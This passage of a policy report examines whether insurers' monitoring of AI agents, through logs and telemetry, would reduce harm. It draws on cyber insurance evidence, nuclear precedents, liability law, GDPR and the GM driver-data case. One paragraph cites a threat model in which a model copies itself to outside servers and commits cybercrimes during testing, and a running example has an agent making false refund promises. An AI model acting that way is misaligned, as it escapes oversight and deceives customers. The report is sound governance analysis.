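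A quarter of 20 groups is only five, and Trout and colleagues pick those five by their results, so some insurers would come out ahead by luck even if all were equally good. Twenty copies of the insurer imagined earlier would each have 1,000 identical policies, ten expected claims a year and an expected loss ratio of about 67 percent. Chance alone would move each loss ratio by about 21 points in a typical year, and the gap between the luckiest five and the unluckiest five would average about 50 points. Large cyber insurers have many more claims, so luck matters less, although a few enormous claims can still determine an insurer's results for the year.

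A fairer test is to choose the best and worst insurers once and see whether the gap between them lasts. Woods and Wolff list loss ratios for individual insurers, taken from the reports of US state insurance regulators, and 12 insurers have figures for every year from 2018 to 2022. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the average loss ratios of the best three and the worst three. The groups are chosen again each year in the middle column and stay as they were in 2018 in the right-hand column.

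| Year | Groups chosen again each year | Groups fixed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49 | 49 |
| 2019 | 38 | 21 |
| 2020 | 75 | 39 |
| 2021 | 79 | 4 |
| 2022 | 62 | 30 |

From 2019 to 2022, the average gap between good and bad insurers is 64 points when the groups change and 23 points when they stay the same, so most of the apparent difference does not last. Axis had the lowest loss ratio of the 12 insurers in 2018, at 7 percent, but reached 105 percent in 2021. Liberty Mutual had the highest loss ratio in 2018, the lowest in 2020 and the highest again in 2022.

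Some differences between insurers do last, though. The fixed groups probably understate them, because one year's result is only a rough guide to skill. Beazley was among the best four insurers in all five years, and AXA was among the worst four in all five. If the order were random each year, there would be only about a one in ten chance of at least one insurer staying in the best four or the worst four throughout. Hartford's loss ratio never went above 32 percent, even at the height of the ransomware surge.

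The widening gap in 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks. The average loss ratio of these 12 insurers rose from 35 percent to 68 percent that year. If every insurer's loss ratio had doubled, the gap between the best and worst would have doubled too, even if no insurer's skill had changed.

A lasting difference in loss ratios also has several possible causes. An insurer that charges the same customers more has a lower loss ratio, because $600,000 of claims is 60 percent of $1 million in premiums but only 40 percent of $1.5 million. Selling to safer industries or offering narrower cover could also lower the ratio. Trout and colleagues note that Beazley and Corvus, a specialist now part of Travelers, pair their insurance with extensive help in preventing losses, and both report low loss ratios. That fits their explanation, but two successful companies are too few to show how much of the result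 comes from monitoring.

### Safer customers or better-chosen ones

Trout and colleagues' other evidence is from Germany, where cyber losses over four years grew by about 70 percent at insured businesses and about 250 percent across the whole economy. The figures come from a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance.

Insurers may have made their customers safer, but they could have produced the same pattern by turning away the companies with the weakest security. Those companies' later losses would count towards the economy's total but not the insured total, even if no business had improved its security. Businesses that buy insurance may also have been more careful to begin with. A difference-in-differences comparison, like the one in the study of American drivers, could separate these explanations.

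Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets a stricter test for insurance than a good loss ratio. Insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only if, after allowing for moral hazard, it brings harm closer to the efficient level than liability would without insurance. An insurer could make excellent profits by using telemetry to pick customers and still fail that test. Trout, who works for AIUC, finds much less potential for such an effect where the risks are small or arise from products, because companies already have market reasons to avoid those accidents. The travel company's false promises are probably a risk of this kind, since passengers who lose money will book elsewhere next time.

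### Scan results and later claims

Studies that match security data with claims avoid some of these problems because they compare customers instead of insurers. The Gallagher Re analyses described earlier do this, and they support using scans to choose customers and set premiums. The analyses come from a broker with a stake in the answer, but the difference in claims they found is large, at more than twofold, and it makes sense that attackers would prefer easy targets.

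This evidence doesn't show that monitoring by insurers reduced anyone's claims. A company with an unpatched server may also have careless staff and poor backups, which patching the server won't fix. Gallagher Re notes that insurers could have data that predicts claims and still fail to use it to make better choices and lower their loss ratios. It estimated that better risk selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16 percent, according to a press article cited by Trout and colleagues. That forecast is about choosing customers and doesn't measure whether insurers make them safer.

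Many cyber insurers now do more than select customers. They keep scanning customers' systems after the sale and warn them about new weaknesses, a practice the industry calls active insurance. This is the closest thing in cyber insurance to the live feed that some people want from AI agents. An insurer could test fairly easily whether these warnings reduce claims by sending them to a random half of its customers for a year and comparing the two halves. If 2 percent of customers normally claim each year and the warnings prevent a fifth of those claims, the test would need about 17,000 customers in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A large cyber insurer, or several together, could enrol that many. Withholding warnings about dangerous flaws is ethically objectionable, but the insurer could warn everyone about the worst flaws and randomise only the other warnings,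 or vary how quickly it follows up.

Without such a trial, the case for active insurance depends on comparisons between insurers, which mix its effect with price, selection and luck.

### Which data changed an insurer's decision

The cyber record contradicts the strongest version of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, in which insurers collect technical data and then ignore it. Insurers have acted on a few simple facts that they could connect to a common kind of loss. The best example is multi-factor authentication, which insurers made a condition of cover once stolen passwords had led to enough ransomware claims. Travelers went to court over it. Some insurers have also used scans to help decide which customers to accept and what to warn them about. Partnerships with cloud companies have let insurers write small policies at a profit, because they get the data without an audit.

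Cyber insurers did much less with detailed information that was expensive to gather and had no demonstrated link to claims. They also demanded less information when business was good. The same could easily happen in AI insurance. Few insurers sell it now, and some of them ask for audits and logs. If claims are low and many competitors enter the market over the next few years, those requirements may be among the first that insurers drop.

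Cyber insurers most readily adopted data that came from outside the customer's network. AI insurers would be at a disadvantage because they would depend mainly on data from inside it, which cyber customers were most reluctant to share. Gallagher Re expected more cyber customers to agree to share such data when premiums were high, because a percentage discount is then worth more.

None of these studies directly compares continuous data with periodic checks, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to fail on any day of the year and stays off until someone checks. With yearly checks, it stays off for six months on average, and with quarterly checks, about six and a half weeks. A live feed would catch the failure almost at once. Switching from yearly to quarterly checks would therefore remove about three quarters of the exposure that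 a live feed would remove, provided that harm arrives at a steady rate.

Cyber insurers have good reason to scan continuously for newly published software flaws. Attackers can automatically search the whole internet for a flaw once it is published, so the first days may be the most dangerous, and a check six weeks later is too late. Multi-factor authentication coverage changes more slowly, so a verified check at each renewal, perhaps with another in between, would catch most problems.

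An AI agent has faults of both kinds. The travel company's agent made $900,000 worth of false promises in a month, which is shorter than the average wait for a quarterly check, but only a live feed of its conversations would have shown them. A feed of settings would have been more useful for catching the rise in the refund limit on June 3. It could have alerted the insurer the same day, while a check on June 30 would have left the higher limit in place for almost four weeks. The software already records that change, so the alert costs little more than the quarterly check.

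## Whether an insurer would monitor in the public's interest

An alert that the refund limit has risen helps passengers only if the insurer responds in a way that protects them. Supporters of insurer monitoring expect that it usually would. They argue that insurers want less harm because they pay for it, and that their monitoring should therefore protect the public. Each step of this argument holds only in some cases.

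### Harm that never becomes a claim

A liability insurer pays only for harm that its policy covers and that the policyholder is legally responsible for. Suppose a currency error leads the travel company's agent to overcharge 20,000 customers a year by $15 each. The customers lose $300,000 a year, but few people sue over $15, so the insurer pays only $10,000. A regular check that costs $25,000 a year and halves the overcharging would save customers $150,000 and the insurer $5,000. Even if the insurer saw the error in the tool-call logs, it would have no financial reason to ask for the check.

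Policy limits create a different gap between the insurer's interest and the public's when losses are very large. Suppose the company faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a failure that does $40 million of harm, far more than it could pay, and its policy limit is $1 million. A better filter would cut the chance to 0.9 percent, preventing $40,000 of expected harm a year and saving the insurer $1,000. A cap on the agent's daily transactions would limit the harm to $2 million without changing the chance of failure. The cap would prevent $380,000 of expected harm a year, but an insurer that looked only at its own claims would ask for the filter, because it would pay its full $1 million after a failure with or without the cap.

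Even an insurer that bears the loss may find it cheaper to raise the price, add an exclusion or refuse to renew than to prevent the loss. If telemetry reveals the false refund promises two weeks before the policy expires, the insurer can let the policy lapse, and the agent will keep running under another insurer's policy. Proeve's article in Insurance Thought Leadership says most insurers have decided, for now, that AI liability can't be insured. An insurer that has excluded AI losses has no financial reason to monitor an agent.

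Insurers can also save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail, and cites research finding that employment insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits rather than to run healthier workplaces. The travel company's insurer might respond to the false promises by recommending a disclaimer under the chat window. If courts accepted the disclaimer, claims would fall, but passengers would lose as much money as before. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This leaves lawyers less to argue about, so prevention becomes a better investment relative to legal defence.

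An insurer that funds safety research also risks having competitors copy the results. Suppose an insurer could spend $200,000 to discover a safeguard that would cut claims across the market by $1 million a year. With a tenth of the market, it would save $100,000 in the first year, and its rivals could learn about the safeguard from its application form. American car insurers addressed this problem by jointly funding an institute that crash-tests cars. Trout notes that the participating insurers cover about 80 percent of the market and that such cooperation is unusual.

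### The debate over insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are the best-known optimists about insurers as regulators. In an article for the Cato Institute, condensed from a 2012 paper, they argue that insurers can and sometimes do regulate conduct better than governments. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win customers. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from every loss the customer avoids. It can also offer a discount for a precaution instead of requiring it, and let each customer decide whether the precaution is worth the cost. Government inspectors often see only a small sample of what an industry does, and they are not paid by results.

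Ben-Shahar and Logue's example of a wider public benefit is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so individual owners buy it less often than would be best for everyone. An insurer with many customers captures more of that benefit, and insurers often give owners a 20 percent discount for installing it.

They also cite evidence that workplace safety improved when insurers tied an employer's premium to its own injury claims, especially at larger firms. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers clearly liable. Machinery and working conditions also changed over those two decades, so insurance doesn't account for the whole fall.

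Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are prominent sceptics. Trout summarises the sceptical view as holding that insurance makes people careless and that the insurer's monitoring is a "Band-Aid" for a problem the insurance created.

In the earlier example, a $20,000 checker cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 10 percent to 6 percent. An uninsured company with plenty of money would hire the checker anyway, so full insurance with monitoring only brings the risk back to 6 percent, the same as without insurance. The policy makes victims more certain of being paid, but it doesn't reduce the number who get hurt.

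Now suppose the company has only $300,000 to lose. Without insurance, checking saves it 4 percent of $300,000, or $12,000, which is less than the $20,000 the checker costs. So it doesn't check, and the risk stays at 10 percent. With insurance and monitoring, it checks and the risk falls to 6 percent, so this time the public is safer. But the company would not choose to buy the monitored policy, which costs $60,000 plus $20,000 for the checker, when going uninsured costs it $30,000 a year on average. It will buy the policy only if a law or an important client requires it.

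### Trout's conditions for less harm

Trout's 2025 framework generalises that comparison. Insurance reduces harm overall if the insurer's efforts raise a firm's level of care by more than moral hazard lowers it. The room for improvement is the gap between the care a firm would take without insurance and the efficient level, at which one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. Insurers can therefore achieve little where firms already take about the right amount of care.

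The framework therefore starts with the reasons a firm might take too little care before anyone insures it:

- It could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
- It expects the government to rescue it or to help its victims.
- It would pay for safety research that competitors could copy, or it is in a race in which other research pays better.
- Its customers can't tell which products are safe, or the whole industry shares one reputation and each firm relies on the others to protect it.
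- It is close to failing and worries more about next month's revenue than about a rare accident.
- Its managers are overconfident, ignore very small probabilities, or expect to have moved on before anything goes wrong.

Trout finds that these problems are worst for catastrophes that hurt outsiders rather than a firm's own customers.

Whether insurers then raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it depends on four things.

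| | Favours prevention | Works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large firms with good records | Many small customers, each costly to assess |
| Risk | Losses big enough to threaten the insurer, with clear and stable liability | Claims that arrive decades later, or technology that changes quickly |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual, which its policyholders own | A general insurer, or a public fund that charges everyone the same |
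| Market | One or a few insurers, which keep the benefit of their research | Many rivals that copy research or compete by asking for less |

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. According to Trout's review, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It had a weak benefit for small, frequent pollution or made it worse. Trout also cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard in American car insurance, so even a large, mature market doesn't guarantee less harm.

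Most of the factors in this table are unfavorable for the travel company. It is a small policyholder with a low coverage limit, the people it harms are its own customers, and its agent runs on technology that changes within a single policy year. The framework therefore gives little reason to expect that monitoring by the company's insurer would make passengers much safer than the threat of lawsuits and lost bookings already does.

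Trout sees much more potential among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Trout concludes that the main reasons are the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, overconfident founders, and the damage that one firm's "AI Three Mile Island" would do to all of them. Developers' inability to pay for a disaster matters less. On 2025 figures, a $20 billion bill would not have bankrupted Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though it plausibly would have bankrupted several start-ups. Some of the evidence for the main reasons is thin. It includes a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, which measures opinion rather than how much care firms take.

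Trout thinks a general requirement to buy AI insurance would waste this potential. If many firms had to carry policies of around $100 million with the usual exclusions, insurers would wait for claims data instead of studying the risk, and the largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to buy insurance, only against named catastrophes and for about $2 billion or more each, and would ban the use of captives. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.6 percent for the travel company. Trout expects most insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would force insurers to create a joint pool.

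A mutual's independence would be questionable. Trout points out that no single developer would control its board, but the developers might all prefer a cheap standard to a strict one. Trout also concedes that where liability depends on negligence, a monopoly insurer may resist better safety practices. Courts often judge negligence by what the industry normally does, so raising that norm would expose the insurer's other customers to more claims.

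### Boilers and reactors

HSB, which now sells AI cover to small businesses, began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, when boiler explosions were a common cause of death in factories and on steamboats. It sold inspections and insurance together. An explosion wrecked the owner's property as well as injuring people, so the owner and the insurer both wanted to prevent explosions. Corrosion and cracks usually develop slowly enough for a periodic visit to catch them, and what an inspector learned about one boiler applied to many others. A single claim could also cost far more than an inspection.

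AI agents share only some of these features, and the cost of inspection severely limits how much monitoring an insurer can justify on a small policy. The travel company's expected claims are $4,000 a year, so monitoring that costs the insurer more than that each year can't pay for itself through avoided claims, even if it prevents every one. An automatic feed of settings could cost less than $4,000 a year, but paying someone to read conversations every week would cost more.

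Nuclear power has better conditions for inspection. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act required operators to carry liability insurance, directed liability towards them and provided government cover for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge where it finds more risk. According to Trout, ANI's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a confidential industry safety index, so the inspections seem to measure safety. ANI can afford the inspections because it has a monopoly on this cover, there are few sites, and each policy is large.

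Trout also credits insurers with estimating risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000. Later accident data was closer to the insurers' figure. But insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, which raises the accident rate inferred from their premiums, so they may have been right partly because they were cautious.

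ANI already insured the industry when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover their own property and outage costs. An operator must belong to INPO to buy the mutual's insurance, and INPO's findings affect the premium. INPO relies largely on peer pressure, but it can also turn to federal regulators, who can revoke a licence. It once engineered the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to those regulators. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90 percent. Insurers, INPO and the regulators were all inspecting the same plants, so nobody can say how much of that fall the insurers caused.

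### When a warning makes the insurer liable

In 1957 a temporary hoist carrying 19 workers fell from the sixth floor of a courthouse under construction in Jacksonville, Florida. Seven died and 12 suffered severe injuries, according to Casemine's *Negligence Liability Arising from Gratuitous Safety Inspections*. The contractor's insurer, American Mutual, had made safety inspections it wasn't obliged to make. The workers and their families sued it for inspecting carelessly and won about $1.57 million at trial. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp* (1964), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the award, applying Florida law.

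An AI insurer with a live feed could face a similar claim. Under a widely cited American rule, someone who takes on a service needed to protect other people can be liable if they perform it carelessly and somebody suffers physical harm. That rule would be little help to passengers who lost only a refund. But if the insurer ignored an alert that the agent was giving advice about allergies, and a traveller then ate an unsafe meal, the traveller could try to sue the insurer directly. The policy's $1 million limit would not cap what the insurer might owe for its own negligence.

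The insurer could reply that it collected the data only to set its price and never undertook to protect anyone. That defence is plausible if the insurer receives a quarterly summary, but much weaker if it has promised to warn the company or can stop the agent. The forms of telemetry that could prevent the most harm therefore carry the most legal risk for the insurer, and an insurer without enough staff to read alerts may prefer not to receive them.

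Florida and Illinois now protect workers' compensation insurers from injured employees' lawsuits over safety inspections, but those statutes would not help an AI insurer sued by a traveller. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) considers both extending such protection, through "Good Samaritan" laws for insurers, and giving insurers a legal duty to regulate their customers' behaviour. Full immunity would make insurers more willing to look at telemetry but would remove one reason to look carefully. A duty that applied only to insurers that collect data would encourage them to collect less. A law could avoid both problems by protecting insurers only if they promptly pass on the warnings they receive.

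### Insurers, private verifiers and public regulators

The main private alternative to insurers is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed body that checks whether AI developers meet safety goals. An argument for IVOs in Fortune (2026) compares them to the outsiders who approve aircraft, assess drug trials and audit company accounts. Auditing is an awkward comparison, because companies choose and pay their own auditors.

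The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same complaint about IVOs, arguing that a verifier has a financial reason to be lenient if the developer selects and pays it. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money.

That is a real advantage, but policyholders choose and pay their insurers too, and cyber insurers dropped checks for years to avoid losing customers. Having capital at risk also disciplines insurers slowly when losses are rare. An insurer that charges far too little to cover a loss with a 1 percent yearly chance has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and by then the underwriter who set the price may have left.

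Fathom, the IVO model's main backer, leaves open in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* whether there should be one verifier or several. A single verifier, or one assigned by the government, would remove much of the conflict that LawAI describes. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage, with easier access to insurance as one reward for taking part. Verifiers could then inspect the systems, while insurers took on the financial risk of relying on the results.

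| | Insurer | Licensed verifier | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Loses money on covered claims | Wants fees, a good reputation and to keep its licence | Has a legal mandate but little reward for results |
| Expertise | Knows claims, but often not AI | Can specialise in AI | Often knows less than the industry |
| Independence | The customer can switch | The developer usually chooses and pays | Needs no customers, but faces lobbying |
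| Accountability | To its owners and insurance supervisors | To the authority that licenses it | To courts, legislators and voters |

A Lawfare article proposes a hybrid based on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would supply the expertise, while the government would approve the rules and make membership compulsory. Nuclear power was regulated in a broadly similar way after 1979.

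Regulators and insurers differ most in how they would respond to a problem revealed by runtime telemetry. A regulator can order a company to act, warn the public and consider harms that no insurance policy covers. An insurer normally owes its customer confidentiality and has no general duty to tell anyone else. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects insurers' caution to encourage better safety standards but doubts that they could entirely replace regulators. Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament, warns in the article that relying on insurers could hurt small European companies. If cover becomes too expensive, some may stop using AI, including companies that would have used it safely.

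### Losses beyond any private limit

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If an AI system caused $500 billion of harm, insurers would pay no more than about 4 percent of it. As with the travel company's insurer and its $1 million limit, a measure that reduced the harm to $50 billion would save them nothing, because the harm would still exceed the amount they cover.

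Trout nevertheless thinks insurers are well suited to catastrophic risks, because a loss that could bankrupt an insurer gives it a powerful reason to study the danger and demand safeguards. This argument is persuasive for safeguards that make a catastrophe less likely, provided the insurer has thought of that catastrophe. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks caused $32.5 billion in losses, many insurers excluded terrorism or left the market.

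Telemetry from deployers might also miss the event. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes while its developer is still testing it. No customer is using the model yet, so only the developer has useful records. An insurer would have no reason to ask for those records unless it covered the developer for that kind of loss.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money than insurers have. Investors in these bonds lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that each AI developer pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of its safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, but investors would rely on someone else to inspect the developers, and investors' losses would stop at the value of the bonds. Victims and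 taxpayers would bear the rest, so monitoring for the largest losses can't be left to those who would bear only a small part of them.

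## Privacy and trade secrets in the logs

Whoever monitors the travel company's agent, whether an insurer, a licensed verifier or a regulator, will handle records about people who never consented to the monitoring. A passenger who asks for a refund doesn't know which insurer covers the company. The same records also contain business secrets of the company and its model provider. Both concerns are much stronger for some kinds of telemetry than for others, and there are ways to limit what an insurer sees, though it learns less as a result.

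### Whose information one trace holds

Suppose that in May a passenger tells the agent she must cancel a trip because her daughter is in hospital. The agent looks up the fare rules, runs a fraud check and requests an $850 refund. An employee approves it, and the agent replies to the passenger.

| Entry in the trace | Whose information it is | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's message | The passenger and her daughter | Names, travel dates and a child's illness |
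| The approval | The employee | Who approved the refund and how quickly, which over months becomes a record of job performance |
| Standing instructions and fare rules | The travel company | How far the agent may go to keep a customer |
| Tool calls | The travel company, its suppliers and the passenger | The booking number, the amount and the fraud checks |
| Filter results and the model's written reasoning | The model provider | What the filter blocks, and text that a competitor could use to train its own model |

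The daughter never used the agent, but the trace records her illness.

Usage-based car insurance mostly avoids this problem. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study chose to share data about themselves and got the discount, whereas the travel company would get the discount by sharing data that is mostly about its customers.

### What European privacy law allows

If the travel company serves people in the European Union, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, limits what it can do with these logs. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with them. The passenger wrote about her daughter to get a refund, and she probably wouldn't expect an insurer to read the message to price a policy. The regulation has looser rules for statistical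 purposes, so the company has a better argument for sharing a quarterly total than her message.

The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* describes data minimisation as processing only the personal data necessary for the purpose. An insurer can calculate what share of large refunds employees review from the number of large refunds and the number reviewed, without collecting any names.

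The company also needs a lawful basis, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is a weak choice because it must be freely given, and a passenger who has to agree before the agent will discuss her refund has little freedom to refuse. A contract is a valid ground only if the passenger is a party to it, so the company's contract with its insurer doesn't count. The most plausible ground is legitimate interests, which requires the company to weigh its need for insurance against the passenger's privacy. The company could probably justify sharing a dozen conversations for a lawsuit, because it can't defend itself without them, but a live feed of 40,000 a month would be much harder to justify.

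Health information has extra protection. To use it, the company would need the passenger's explicit consent or a specific exception, such as the one for defending legal claims. That exception could cover the passenger's allergy in a lawsuit over an unsafe meal, but it would be hard to apply to routine policy pricing.

Employees have similar rights, and their consent is even more doubtful because they may fear saying no to their employer. In Germany, an employer also needs its works council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. The travel company could replace each name with a code (pseudonymisation), but if only one person reviews refunds, the code won't hide who that person is.

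The rules on coded data may soon change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The company can still keep logs long enough to deal with late claims. The GDPR sets no maximum retention period, but the company must be able to justify the one it chooses. It could keep full conversations until the deadline for lawsuits has passed and restrict access to the people who handle claims.

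### When the provider has promised to keep nothing

Some businesses buy AI services on terms that forbid the model provider from storing their prompts and outputs after responding. A bank may insist on such terms, and the travel company may have promised them to its corporate clients. A provider that followed these terms would have no traces to give an insurer, and it would have to break its contract to start storing them.

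The provider could still report the model version and the number of requests, since neither requires keeping any text. It might also count outputs by topic as they pass through and store only the totals, although a strict contract could forbid that too. The data partnerships that Trout and colleagues propose are therefore better suited to settings and counts than to traces. The restriction usually binds only the provider, so the travel company can keep its own copy of each conversation.

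### General Motors and ten million drivers

General Motors (GM) ran its Smart Driver programme from 2016 to 2024 and presented it as a way for car owners to improve their driving. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GM and its subsidiary OnStar of using a misleading sign-up process and selling the data without drivers' consent. According to the FTC, GM recorded some drivers' precise location every three seconds and sold records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set rates and refuse cover.

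The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* explains that the agencies used each car's identification number to link the events to a named driver. A booking number in a tool-call log could identify a passenger in the same way. Many drivers found out only when their insurer raised their premium or cancelled their policy. One complained to GM that they paid the company and it was now making them pay their insurer more.

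The FTC made its order final on January 14, 2026, a date given by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The main terms, as set out in the FTC's announcement and its replies to public comments, are:

- For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, even if a driver agrees.
- For 20 years, GM needs a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with a few exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. It must ask separately for each unrelated service.
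- Drivers can withdraw consent, get a copy of their data, have it deleted, and turn off precise location tracking if the car allows it.
- GM must delete the data it collected without consent and ask the companies that received it to do the same. It must stop sharing with any company that doesn't confirm receiving the request.
- GM must set a retention schedule and list on a public web page the third parties that receive the data.

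The order included no payment because a Supreme Court ruling prevents the FTC from obtaining money in a case like this, but the states could obtain it. California settled for $12.75 million in May 2026, and in October GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states said GM had sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers. California's investigators estimated GM's revenue from the sales at only about $20 million.

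The insurers' trade association objected to the FTC order's five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers could still send data directly to their insurers through a phone app or a device in the car. The order therefore allows the kind of voluntary programme that Jin and Vasserman studied.

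The order binds only GM, but data would take a similar route under the plan for model providers to send insurers data about their customers. Like the driver, the travel company buys a product from a seller that reports how it uses the product. A provider that wants to avoid GM's mistake should ask each business customer for express permission and tell it exactly which signals the insurer will receive. That would protect the travel company but not its passengers, so the signals should contain no passenger data.

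Data is difficult to delete after it has spread. The states alleged that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they weren't enrolled in the programme, and later removed them from it without telling them. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that nobody withdrew these customers' data from the brokers and insurers that already had it.

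Restrictions on how insurers use data can protect people even when consent fails. California bars car insurers from using driving data to set rates, and the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) says this is probably why GM's sales of driving data did not raise premiums there. An AI policy could similarly let the insurer use the travel company's logs to price that company's cover and settle its claims, but bar the insurer from using them to price travel or health insurance for the passengers who appear in the logs.

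### What a rival could learn

The agent's standing instructions may be the most valuable text in the trace to a competitor. They might tell the agent to offer a voucher first, add 10 percent if the passenger refuses, and pay cash only if the passenger mentions a lawyer. A rival could copy the method, and passengers who heard about it would mention a lawyer to get cash. The order of the tool calls shows which fraud checks the company uses and when a person steps in. Even totals reveal business information, such as June's average refund of $220, and daily conversation counts might show how well a new route was selling.

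A company can normally share trade secrets with an insurer under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection. In both the United States and the European Union, a trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Sharing it with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential can destroy the protection, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The agreement should therefore bind everyone who might see the logs, including the broker, the reinsurer and any outside claims expert. Its value is still limited, because a court can award damages after a leak but can't make the information secret again.

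An insurer could also hurt the travel company without leaking its data. If it sees that the company's review rule halves refund errors, it will want to recommend the rule to its other customers, some of which are rivals. Supporters of insurer monitoring see spreading good practice as a benefit, but the company that paid to develop the rule loses its advantage. The policy could let the insurer share safeguards but not commercial methods. A rule about when to pay refunds is both, so the policy would have to specify how to treat it.

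Collecting rivals' data in one place may also raise competition concerns. Trout and colleagues say US antitrust law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act partially exempts the insurance business. That exemption would not protect travel companies that used a shared insurer to learn one another's refund terms.

### One store for many companies

An insurer with 1,000 customers like the travel company would receive 40 million conversations a month if it demanded full traces. Some would contain passport numbers or passwords that passengers had typed by mistake. Attackers who obtained the logs could learn that nobody reviews refunds under $1,000, or compare blocked requests with similar ones that the filter allowed.

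Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of leaking its own logs. On average, ten companies have a leak each year. If the insurer keeps a copy of all the logs, also with a 1 percent yearly chance of a leak, the expected number of exposures doubles to 20 a year. The extra ten come from a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 companies' logs are exposed at once. If the insurer also sells these companies cyber cover, keeping the copies creates a new accumulation risk, because one leak could lead to claims from all of them.

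Insurers can reply that they already protect medical records and claims files, and that their security may be better than a small company's. With a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, the central copy would add only one expected exposure a year. But Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* notes that many companies refused to give data on cyber losses to a trusted third party because someone might steal it or disclose it by accident. The insurer can avoid most of the risk by collecting traces only after a claim and deleting them once it has settled the case.

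### Doing the calculation where the data is

The simplest way for the company to share less data is to calculate agreed metrics on its own servers and send the insurer only the results. For example, monthly counts of the refunds that staff reviewed and rejected would show that reviews fell sharply in June, but would not identify any passengers.

An insurer that receives summary figures instead of the full log has to ask for the right ones. The rejection rate was 3 percent in May and 2.7 percent in June, so an insurer that received only the rate would think little had changed. With the full log, it could investigate new questions later. If it receives only summary figures, it also has to trust the company to run the agreed calculation on complete data.

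A secure enclave can provide some of that trust. It is a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner. The processor signs a statement identifying the program that is running, so the insurer can check that nobody has swapped the program. The travel company would feed its traces into the enclave, and only the agreed results would come out.

The program could use an AI model to compare the agent's promises with the fare rules and report the number of mismatches. This might have caught the false refund promises within days without showing the insurer any conversations. The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged half a percent of 40,000 conversations a month, someone at the company would have to read 200 false alarms.

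Using an enclave requires both the insurer and the company to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves, such as the Foreshadow attack on Intel chips in 2018. The signed statement proves which program ran, but not that the company supplied all its conversations.

### An independent intermediary

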